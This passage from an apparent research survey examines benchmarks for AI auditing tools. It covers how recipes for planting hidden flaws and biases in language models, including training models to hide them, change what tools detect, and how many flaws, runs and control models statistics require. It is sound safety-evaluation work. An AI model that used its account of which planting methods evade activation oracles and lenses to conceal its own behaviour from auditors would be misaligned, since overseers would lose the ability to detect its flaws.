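Even with the strength of the flaw held nearly constant, the recipe had a large effect on how well the tools read it, and the order of the recipes changed from flaw to flaw. The integrated recipe was the most consistent. For activation oracles and steering, it gave essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores for every flaw on both base models. Further experiments varied other parts of the process:

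| Change | Effect on how well the tools read the flaw |
|---|---|
| Same training data in a different order (cake flaw only) | Little change under almost every recipe |
| Synthetic training data instead of data from existing collections (submarine flaw only) | Generally lower, by amounts that differ between recipes |
| Equal amount of unrelated text mixed in | In eight comparisons with activation oracles, two clearly lower, two clearly higher, four about the same |
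| Gemma instead of OLMo as the base model | Order of recipes similar for the food flaw, different for the cake flaw, mixed for the submarine flaw |
| A second model learns the flaw from the first model's replies | Accuracy of activation oracles 16.3% on average, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models |

The first row comes closest to planting the same flaw again. Szablewski and colleagues trained each OLMo version of the cake flaw three times, shuffling the data each time. The scores varied little compared with the differences between recipes, which is reassuring. However, the tools mostly did badly on the cake flaw, and scores near zero have little room to vary. Scores might vary more for a flaw that the tools can often read.

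The second row shows that new training data can change the result even when the flaw, the method and the strength of the behaviour stay the same. The two sets of submarine data came from different procedures, so this is a bigger change than a fresh batch from the same procedure. Still, anyone who replants a flaw to check a result should probably write new data, because shuffling the old data may make the result look more stable than it is.

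Adding unrelated text had been a popular remedy for flaws that are too easy to detect. Julian Minder and colleagues had found that even a small amount reliably made flaws harder to detect from changes in a model's internal activity. In the experiments of Szablewski and colleagues, a much larger amount sometimes made flaws easier to detect.

The last row involves distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the replies of another (the teacher). The researchers trained 96 students, each from a teacher built on the other base model, and tried to match each student to its teacher in how often it showed the flaw. Activation oracles identified the flaw in 28.9% of cases for students of transcript-trained teachers but only 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that itself affects the model,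 and that students avoid this effect because they are trained only on the teacher's fairly normal replies. A laboratory could make activation oracles look quite good or almost useless by changing how it trains the teacher, without changing the flaw or how often it shows.

The recipe could lower every tool's score without changing their ranking. This experiment can show only indirectly whether the recipe changes the ranking, because it measures the tools on different scales, and for the same reason the scores can't show which tool is best. Activation oracles are scored by the share of correct answers, steering by a judge's rating from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by the probability they assign to words related to the flaw.

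The same recipe affected the tools' scores differently. For the Italian food flaw, the integrated recipe gave low scores for activation oracles and steering but not for the logit lens. A benchmark built with that recipe would therefore make the logit lens look better, relative to the other two, than a benchmark built with some of the other recipes would. Such differences can change the ranking if the tools' scores are already close.

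The effect of the recipe also depends on whether the auditor can compare the target model with the original model it was made from, as the tools could in the main experiments. Activation oracles' scores on the Italian food flaw differed greatly between recipes with that comparison, but were about the same without it. The tools generally did worse without the original, and an auditor of a newly released model will often have no suitable one.

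All this evidence comes from three harmless flaws in models with about a billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in AuditBench. It is strong evidence that the recipe can matter a lot, because the researchers changed the recipe and kept most other things the same. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would typically be for the flaws auditors worry about, in models large enough to hide them well.

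### When planting a flaw damages the model

Some of these differences between recipes may arise because planting a flaw also changes the rest of the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured this side effect by comparing target models with the original models on general knowledge, conversation quality, and how natural their written reasoning and internal activity looked.

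They began with 80 models from Pando, a public collection in which each model follows a hidden rule when making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. Pando's developers had planted the rules with SFT. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% for natural reasoning. One model, trained only to answer yes or no, gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who relied on asking questions would do badly on such a model for reasons unrelated to how well the rule is hidden.

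Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules again with DPO, which undid much of the damage, and tested nine tools on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. Changes in the damage scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement.

They found something similar in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens read a model's flaw better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76 (where 1 would be a perfect relationship). The models that planting had damaged most were harder to read, although researchers usually worry that planting a flaw makes it unrealistically easy to read.

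Wang and colleagues next built target models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with three biases in medical reasoning. The biases favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. They planted each bias with SFT and with DPO, with and without ordinary chat data. They also tried merging, which averages the weights of the biased model with those of the original.

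An AI investigator ran three audits on each of the 163 models that showed their bias reliably enough. It could question the model and read its reasoning, and in some conditions could also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder. A judge then rated the investigator's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The investigator did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. All three tools helped with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the average rating for the age bias by 0.21. A benchmark with only one of these biases would therefore rank honesty steering above or below no tool depending on which bias it contained. The biases shared a base model, a set of recipes and an investigator, so the reversal probably comes from the biases or the data used to plant them. However, the drop is small on a five-point scale, and three biases are too few to show how common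 such reversals are.

Much of the difference in difficulty came from how often the models' reasoning cited the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for their answer. An investigator with no extra tool did better on models that did this more often (a correlation of 0.79). A tool can add less when the reasoning already reveals the bias.

The amount of damage seems to have affected how high the tools scored more than how they ranked. Wang and colleagues report that damage was related to the investigator's success in a similar way whichever tool the investigator had. But the direction of the relationship differed between biases. Among models with the race bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge gave clearer signs of the bias in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability gave weaker signs (a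 correlation of −0.40). A benchmark designer therefore can't assume that repairing the damage will make all flaws easier to read, or all of them harder.

AuditBench gives clearer evidence that the recipe can change the order as well. On average, its interpretability tools did better than using no tool on document-trained models taught to hide their flaws with SFT, but worse than using no tool on the models taught to hide them with KTO. AuditBench's recipes differ more from each other than those in the medical experiment, since KTO trains the model directly against confessing. Some of the change may come from differences in the strength of the flaws, which AuditBench did not match.

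The two papers on recipes give benchmark designers different advice. Wang and colleagues recommend planting flaws with DPO, leaving out ordinary chat data unless there is a specific need for it, and merging the result partway back towards the original model. Chat data made the models' reasoning look less natural in all six of their comparisons. A small amount of merging did little to weaken the planted flaw. In one model with the age bias, a mixture of 80% biased model and 20% original showed the bias about as often as the unmerged model did, and was closer to the original in other respects. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models from many recipes, including distilled ones, and not treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself.

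The second approach seems safer for ranking tools. If the order of the tools depends on the recipe, a benchmark with only one recipe can't reveal this, however good the recipe is. Also, models that closely resemble the original are a good test only if real flaws leave a model otherwise much the same, which is plausible but unproven. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are stand-ins for realism and that developers could over-optimize for them. A benchmark can combine the two approaches by using several recipes and checking each model for damage and for how often it shows its flaw.

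### Behaviour that nobody planted

No recipe for planting a flaw guarantees that it will resemble one that arises by itself. Karvonen and colleagues studied natural behaviour and found no uplift from three interpretability tools. Their study used a system called CHIVE, in which an AI agent looks through a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real users, for something unexpected, such as the wrong range for the randomNum function. The agent then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

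From these experiments they built a set of claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A second agent read the original conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some conditions it could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences.

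The tools gave no uplift on either main target model, Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn this result. They replaced the predicting agent, Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied the number of tool calls, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools' outputs did change the agent's answers, sometimes for the better, but other outputs misled it or omitted important information, which cancelled the gains.

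Karvonen and colleagues attribute this mainly to planted flaws being unusually easy to read. When a model has a secret word, for example, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before it replies and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the conversation, such as the name of a parameter, so nothing stands out. The tools' output nearly always included both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Of the natural-language autoencoder's claims whose edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% explicitly stated that one thing caused the other.

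Experiments by Szablewski and colleagues independently support this explanation. When they planted a flaw in a more natural way, through the integrated recipe or distillation, activation oracles were usually worse at reading it, even though the flaw showed about as often.

However, the task was different too. An investigator looking for a planted flaw has to find the right idea among countless possibilities, and a vague hint may be enough. CHIVE supplies the idea, and the agent only has to judge whether it is right. A tool could be good at suggesting causes but bad at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this explains much. They looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But four cases are few, and published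 examples may be easier to understand than most.

The restriction to reading may matter more. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent in CHIVE edit the prompt or change the model's internal activity, because either would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This excluded steering and every tool that works by prompting, including the three best tools in AuditBench. It also made reading tools less useful, because the agent could not follow up a hint by questioning the target model. In AuditBench, the investigator could see a feature about AI regulation and then question the model about regulation until its answers showed its bias.

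There may also have been little left for a tool to add. Some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without trying it, and nobody knows how well the best possible predictor would do. In another part of the study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models came close to Claude Opus, which had read only the conversation, but did not clearly surpass it. This could be because the conversation already contained most of the available information, or because the training method was limited.

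The contrast with planted flaws is also smaller than it first appears. In the revised results of Sheshadri and colleagues, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on planted flaws, so their failure on natural behaviour is largely consistent with that result. Activation oracles did somewhat better, beating the no-tool baseline on 8 of the 14 planted flaws, so their lack of any uplift in CHIVE is more disappointing.

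Of these explanations, the unusual readability of planted flaws has the best evidence, because Szablewski and colleagues changed how they planted a flaw while keeping the flaw and the tools the same. The task or the restriction to reading could still have a large effect. The cleanest test would be to ask the same kind of prediction question about models with planted flaws, under the same restriction. If the tools helped there, neither the task nor the restriction could fully explain why they failed on natural behaviour.

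## How many flaws it takes to tell two tools apart

A benchmark with perfectly realistic flaws can still be too small to show which of two tools is better. The number of flaws it needs depends on how far apart the tools are and on how much the gap between them varies from flaw to flaw. Standard formulas give this number, and researchers have checked them on several other kinds of benchmark. For auditing tools, we can only estimate it roughly from the published success rates, because we have to assume how much the gap varies.

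### One yes-or-no result per flaw

In the simplest design, each tool gets one attempt at each flaw. If both tools find a flaw or both miss it, the result favours neither. All the evidence about which tool is better therefore comes from the flaws that only one tool finds.

McNemar's test uses only the flaws that one tool finds and the other misses. If the tools are equally good, each of these flaws is as likely to favour tool A as tool B, like a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Six do so about 3.1% of the time. The exact version of the test therefore needs at least six such flaws to show a difference, and if there are only six, they must all favour the same tool.

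Tool A has then found six more flaws than tool B, so the smallest gap the test can detect in a benchmark of n flaws is 6/n. With 14 flaws, that is 43 percentage points. The required gap grows if B finds any flaws that A misses. If B finds one, A must find eight that B misses, a gap of 50 points. If B finds two, A must find ten, a gap of 57 points.

The true gap must be even larger for the benchmark to detect it reliably, because the flaws tested may happen to put one tool at a disadvantage. With 14 flaws, the true gap must be about 51 points to give 80% power, even if B never finds a flaw that A misses.

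Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a survey on two chatbots, one of which is preferred by 65% of the population. A survey of 25 people gives a significant result about 30% of the time. Significance requires at least 18 of the 25 (72%) to prefer that chatbot, so every significant result overstates the preference. Likewise, if two auditing tools truly differ by 20 points, a benchmark with 14 flaws and one result per flaw can detect the difference only when the measured gap is more than 40 points.

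### The sample size for a given gap

To plan a benchmark, we can score each flaw +1 if only tool A finds it, −1 if only tool B does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap between the two success rates. Let d be the share of flaws that only one tool finds. The variance of one score is d minus the square of the gap, or about d when the gap is small. The standard error of the average over n flaws is then about the square root of d/n.

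For 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors for the 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, and another 0.84 is enough for it to do so in 80% of experiments. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, so the number of flaws is approximately

n = 7.84 × d / gap²

If the tools differ on 30% of flaws, a benchmark needs about 235 flaws to detect a gap of 10 points and 59 to detect a gap of 20. Halving the gap quadruples the number of flaws:

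| Share of flaws on which the tools differ | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 627 flaws | 157 flaws | 39 flaws |
| 30% | 941 flaws | 235 flaws | 59 flaws |
| 50% | 1,568 flaws | 392 flaws | 98 flaws |

If two tools differ on only 30% of flaws, 14 flaws are too few to detect any gap between them with 80% power. The largest possible gap is 30 percentage points, which occurs when the same tool does better on every flaw where they differ. McNemar's test would detect even that gap only about 22% of the time.

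The table also shows why a laboratory should test both tools on the same flaws. Two tools that each find half the flaws, independently of each other, differ on 50% of them. Usually both tools tend to miss the same flaws, which lowers d. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model benchmarks, calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data.

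### What existing benchmarks can resolve

Card and colleagues published an early survey of statistical power in language research. They estimated power by simulating thousands of experiments with a known difference between two models and counting how often McNemar's test detected it. The inputs were the expected difference and how often the two models would agree, which is 1 minus d.

Card and colleagues applied this to the GLUE benchmark, a collection of language-understanding tests, as it stood in May 2020. On WNLI, its smallest test set, a new model would have had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average improvement researchers had claimed there was 1.7 points. Two larger sets, with more than 1,700 items each, were also too small for the improvements researchers usually claimed. They estimated that only 46% of the published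 comparisons had adequate power.

Benchmarks for AI agents are often much smaller because each task takes a lot of work to write and run. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed public results from seven of them. They calculated the 6/n limit for each and used the observed pattern of disagreement between agents to simulate the gap needed for 80% power. The last row below adds the corresponding calculation for 14 planted flaws.

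| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap the exact test can resolve | True gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 points | 24.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 points | 30.2 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 points | 12.2 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
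| USACO | 307 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 14 planted flaws, one result each | 14 | 42.9 points | at least 51 points |

The gap needed to tell two agents apart depends on more than the number of tasks. TAU-bench Airline has slightly more tasks than SWE-bench Verified Mini but needs a much larger gap, presumably because its agents disagree on a larger share of tasks. On AssistantBench, the best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair of agents could have differed significantly under the exact test.

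These limits can leave buyers unable to tell whether a more expensive agent is better. Srinivasan and Menzies listed the agents that were more accurate than every cheaper one, then compared each with the next more expensive agent on the list. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the leading agent cost about $171 to run and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34, but the 48 tasks were too few to show that it was really better.

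The two agents may still differ in quality. Srinivasan and Menzies also tested whether pairs of agents on this benchmark were within 10 points of each other, and could confirm it for only 4.8% of pairs. For most of the unresolved pairs, the data don't rule out a difference large enough to matter. Two auditing tools with overlapping confidence intervals may likewise differ in quality.

Developers can report the smallest difference their benchmark can detect. Khan and Kumar (2026) state that *PolyRoute*, their test of sorting customer messages in 12 languages, has 322 messages and cannot resolve differences below about 4 points among the top systems. This tells users that a 2-point lead among those systems means little. At a strict 1% threshold, the benchmark separated 55 of the 78 pairs of systems they tested.

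### More flaws or more runs

An AI investigator can attempt the same flaw many times, so each tool gets a success rate on each flaw instead of a single yes or no. The precision of a comparison then depends on two kinds of variation. The between-flaw variance describes how much the true gap between the tools differs from flaw to flaw. The run variance describes how much the result of one run with each tool varies by chance on the same flaw. For equal numbers of runs on every flaw,

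variance of the average gap = (between-flaw variance + run variance / runs per flaw) / number of flaws

Extra runs reduce only the run variance, while extra flaws reduce both the run variance and the between-flaw variance. Once the run variance is small compared with the between-flaw variance, more runs make almost no difference.

The table below assumes that the true gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across flaws. It also assumes the maximum run variance, which occurs when both tools succeed about half the time on every flaw.

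| Flaws | Runs per flaw with each tool | Total runs per tool | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 14 | 20.0 points |
| 14 | 16 | 224 | 8.2 points |
| 14 | 64 | 896 | 7.1 points |
| 14 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.7 points |
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 4.1 points |
| 224 | 4 | 896 | 2.9 points |

The third row matches AuditBench, which has 64 runs per flaw with each tool (16 on each of four target models). Increasing the runs per flaw from 16 to 64 lowers the standard error by only about a point. Spreading the same 896 runs over 56 flaws lowers it by another three points.

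Miller derives the same relationship for comparing two language models. In one example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. In another example, with no run variance at all, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, from which Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. (Miller uses a between-question variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the figure to about 727.)

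Repetition is sometimes useful. In a survey of experiments in which people rated computer-written text, Card and colleagues found that the most common design had about 100 items with three ratings each. They recommended more raters per item in particular, presumably because three ratings left a lot of noise in each item's average. Under the formula, whether repetition is useful or wasteful depends on which variance is larger.

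For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per flaw is the square root of the product of two ratios: run variance to between-flaw variance, and the cost of planting a flaw to the cost of a pair of runs, one with each tool. With the variances assumed in the table, the first ratio is 8. If planting a flaw costs as much as 100 pairs of runs, the best number is about 28. AuditBench's 64 runs per flaw would be ideal if planting a flaw cost as much as about 500 pairs. Given how much work each flaw took, 64 runs may not have been too many for comparing two tools.

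In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates in GSM-Symbolic, where each template has many variants, and measured how much one language model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one problem from each, 3.9 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the model's success, so another variant of the same template added little information. With 20 templates, doubling the number of variants would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

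The result was very different for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects. A typical system's success varied little between projects, so 40 tasks from two projects were still about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

Survey statisticians summarize this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per source and ρ is the share of variance that lies between sources. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. AuditBench has 56 target models, four for each flaw. They would be equivalent to about 17 independent models if ρ were 0.74, as in the mathematics benchmark, and about 50 if ρ were 0.037, as in the coding benchmark. Both values of ρ come from the scores of single AI systems, so neither can replace a measurement of the gap between two auditing tools.

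All these calculations treat the flaws as a sample from a much larger set. If a developer has a closed list of 20 known flaws and the benchmark includes 14 of them chosen at random, only six are left untested, and the part of the standard error due to sampling flaws falls by about 45%. Qiu found such corrections essential for predicting the spread of scores when a benchmark used a large share of the available sources.

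### The gaps between tools in AuditBench

In AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs with scaffolded text completion and 53.2% with scaffolded user sampling. If the 896 runs per tool were all independent, this 4.8-point gap would have a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 9.4 points, so text completion's lead would look barely significant.

But the runs cover only 14 flaws. With the assumed standard deviation of 25 points across flaws, the standard error is 25 divided by the square root of 14, or 6.7 points. The interval extends about 14 points to either side, from roughly 10 points in user sampling's favour to 19 in text completion's. The remaining run variance would widen it by at most another point on each side. AuditBench therefore gives very little reason to expect that text completion would beat user sampling on a new set of flaws.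 To detect a true gap of 4.8 points with 80% power, a benchmark would need about 210 flaws, roughly 15 times as many as AuditBench has.

Text completion's lead over using no tool is much more secure. It was 22.5 points, and on the same assumption the interval runs from about 8 to 37 points. About a dozen flaws are enough to detect a gap that large. AuditBench therefore has about the right number of flaws to show that its best tool helps, but far too few to rank that tool above the runner-up.

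The number of flaws needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 25 points, which we can partly check against the published counts. Compared with using no tool, Petri gained about 38 points on deference to users and lost 36 on concern for animal welfare. Those two results would imply a standard deviation of nearly 15 points even if Petri's effect on the other 12 flaws never varied. The real value is probably higher, since the other effects are unlikely to be identical. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two flaws to illustrate a contrast, and two scaffolded tools may be more alike than Petri and no tool are.

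| Assumed standard deviation across flaws | Half-width of the interval with 14 flaws | Flaws needed for a 4.8-point gap | Flaws needed for a 22.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 9 points | about 80 | about 6 |
| 25 points | 14 points | about 210 | about 12 |
| 35 points | 20 points | about 420 | about 21 |

In every row, 14 flaws are far too few to establish the 4.8-point gap. They are enough to detect the larger gap with 80% power in the first two rows, but not in the third.

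Sheshadri and colleagues plot the result of every tool on every target model, so the standard deviation could be measured instead of assumed. This would involve averaging each tool's four results for a flaw, subtracting one tool's average from the other's, and taking the standard deviation of the 14 differences. The result would still be rough. If it came out at 25 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 40, and the number of flaws needed for the 4.8-point gap anywhere from about 110 to 550.

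Another simple test is to count the flaws on which a tool beats the no-tool baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues describe activation oracles and one form of steering as the strongest interpretability tools, and each beat the baseline on 8 of 14 flaws. A tool that made no difference would win on about 7 on average, and on 8 or more about 40% of the time. To reach statistical significance, a tool would have to win on at least 12.

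Winning on 8 of 14 flaws is not, by itself, evidence that a tool works. Exact ties could change this, because a tie favours neither side. Eight wins would be significant if the tool had lost on no more than one flaw and tied on the rest, but that many ties are unlikely when success rates are based on at least 16 runs. The count also ignores the sizes of the wins and losses, so a tool with 8 large wins and 6 small losses might still be useful on average.

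### Normal approximations with few flaws

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the sample-size formula come from the normal curve. According to the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results follow that curve closely. Miller recommends standard errors based on the theorem for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) warn that confidence intervals based on the theorem are too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items.

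Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known success rates. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, was also unreliable. When two models answered the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods they tried gave intervals that were much too narrow in small samples.

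If a tool finds all 14 flaws, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the tool could never fail. The Wilson interval, one alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single success rate, runs from about 78% to 100%.

McNemar's test has a normal approximation too, and it fails in the same way. Under it, only four splits in the same direction count as a significant difference, although four splits would all go the same way 12.5% of the time if the tools were equally good. A laboratory with 14 flaws could therefore announce a winner from a 29-point gap that luck easily explains. The exact version avoids this error and takes no more effort.

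Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing two models with Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which success rates are plausible. These intervals performed best in the simulations, partly because the simulated success rates came from the same flat distribution that the method assumed. When the two distributions didn't match, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation.

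The warning conflicts with Miller only on how to turn a variance into an interval. Miller's separation of question variance from run variance doesn't depend on the normal curve, so it is still a reason to test more flaws. For an average gap over 14 flaws, a common remedy is to replace 1.96 with 2.16, from Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating the variance from few values. That widens the interval for the gap between AuditBench's top two tools from 13 to 14 points on either side. The t distribution works well if the gaps vary fairly evenly around their average, but it is less reliable if a single flaw dominates the result, as the invented coding flaw did.

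Test cases that share a flaw need another remedy. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group, and found that they could be more than three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test with several questions per passage. With few groups, even clustered standard errors tend to be too small. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%. Estimating the variation between templates from separate pilot data and widening the intervals to match raised coverage to at least 93%.

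Existing results from earlier auditing tools could serve as the pilot, so no separate pilot would be needed. Qiu found that results from three earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one on the coding benchmark. But on the mathematics benchmark, where the pilot had to use different questions from the main test, predictions were much less reliable when the pilot had fewer than 15 source questions. All the earlier results on AuditBench come from the same 14 flaws, so as a pilot they are at best about the minimum useful size.

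### Models without a planted flaw

AuditBench's success rates leave out false alarms. To measure them, a benchmark needs control models, which go through similar training but have no planted flaw. The number of controls matters for the same reason the number of flaws does.

If an investigator raises no false alarms on n controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be about 5%. This approximation slightly overstates the upper limit when n is small. For 14 controls, it gives 21% instead of the exact 19%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60 controls without a false alarm, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

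A tool that raises no false alarms on 14 controls could still have a false-alarm rate of 19%, which would be serious if flaws were rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a flaw and the tool finds 58% of them, as the best tool did in AuditBench. It would find 29 flawed models but also raise about 180 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

Repeated runs on the same control add less information than runs on new controls. If an investigator makes 16 runs on each of five controls, all 80 results may depend on the quirks of five models, so it is safest to set n at 5. McNemar's test also applies when comparing two tools' false-alarm rates, and it again requires at least six controls on which one tool raises an alarm and the other does not.

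The 3/n rule also applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful reply are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the same standard requires about 300,000 prompts. Kaur checked eight test suites and concludes that current suites are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. These calculations assume that the prompts are roughly independent, so a suite with many variants of the same request would have to be larger.

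Kaur also shows why a high hit rate is not enough. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would still succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. By the same reasoning, an auditing tool that makes an investigator suspicious of nearly every model is of little use, even if it helps to find many planted flaws.

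A benchmark can build this in by scoring matched pairs. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which an AI agent receives the same request twice, once with authorization and once without. The agent passes only if it carries out the authorized request and refuses the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Even when ten leading models had all the information they needed, they passed only 49% of pairs on average. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every unauthorized action would raise this to just 63%, because the models also failed to carry out many authorized requests, which a score based on refusals alone would have missed.

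An auditing benchmark could pair each target model with a control that had the same training apart from the flaw. The investigator would have to name the flaw in the target and report no flaw in the control, an answer that AuditBench's rules don't allow. Each pair would still count as one test case, because the two models share most of their training.

It is hard to make a control with no flaws. AuditBench's base model had quirks of its own, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. The data error that led them to retrain half the target models also created a new quirk. In about 11% of the affected training pairs, the model learned to produce a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. Some models then began to finish their answers by inventing the user's next message. The researchers found this habit in about 20% of 11,060 audit transcripts, nearly all from models trained with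 KTO. If a laboratory trained its controls on the same faulty data, the benchmark would count a correct report of the habit as a false alarm.

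## How far the order of several tools can be trusted

AuditBench's 13 configurations form 78 pairs, so ranking the configurations by success rate means making 78 claims about which of two is better. A laboratory that only wants a good tool needs fewer of those claims to be right than one that wants the whole order.

### What 78 comparisons cost

Suppose all 13 configurations were equally good. Each comparison would have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, so a laboratory that tested every pair could expect about four false findings. These would tend to cluster, because an unlucky configuration looks bad in all 12 of its comparisons. Even so, the laboratory would report at least one false difference about 76% of the time, assuming the averages are equally noisy and normally distributed.

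The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but each difference then has to be larger to be statistically significant. The table below shows how much larger, again assuming that the gap between two configurations has a standard deviation of 25 points across flaws, which gives a standard error of 6.7 points with 14 flaws.

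| Planned comparisons | Threshold for each | Lead needed with 14 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 5% | about 14 points |
| Each of 12 tools against no tool | 0.42% | about 23 points |
| All 78 pairs | 0.064% | about 30 points |

Scaffolded text completion's lead of 22.5 points over no tool is easily significant if the laboratory planned only that comparison, but falls just short after a correction for all 12 comparisons with no tool. The earlier table of overall success rates covers nine configurations, or 36 pairs. After a correction for all 78 pairs, only two of those 36 differences would be significant, namely the leads of scaffolded text completion and scaffolded user sampling over honesty steering.

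If the laboratory only counts the flaws on which one tool beats another, a tool has to win on 12 of 14 to show a significant difference without the correction, and on all 14 with it. The correction also means that a benchmark would need about 490 flaws instead of about 210 to detect a true gap of 4.8 points with 80% power.

Some corrections are less strict than Bonferroni's. Holm's method tests the most significant difference at the Bonferroni threshold, the next at a slightly easier one, and so on until a comparison fails. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and never finds fewer differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share of the reported differences.

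Srinivasan and Menzies applied two of these corrections to their seven agent benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of agent pairs that did not differ significantly.

| Benchmark | Pairs of agents | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 105 | 21.0% | 21.9% | 36.2% |
| GAIA | 595 | 31.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 561 | 36.9% | 40.1% | 62.6% |
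| CORE-Bench | 1,830 | 58.7% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 1,081 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 96.4% |
| SciCode | 703 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AssistantBench | 496 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg method removes few significant differences on the benchmarks where many pairs clearly differ. The Bonferroni correction removes many on every benchmark and leaves hardly any on CORE-Bench and TAU-bench Airline.

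The milder method seems reasonable for drawing up a shortlist of auditing tools, since a false finding would only lead to some further testing. A laboratory that wants to publish the complete order needs the stricter protection, because one false difference is enough to make the order wrong. It can reduce the number of test cases it needs by deciding in advance which few comparisons matter.

### Choosing the best tool

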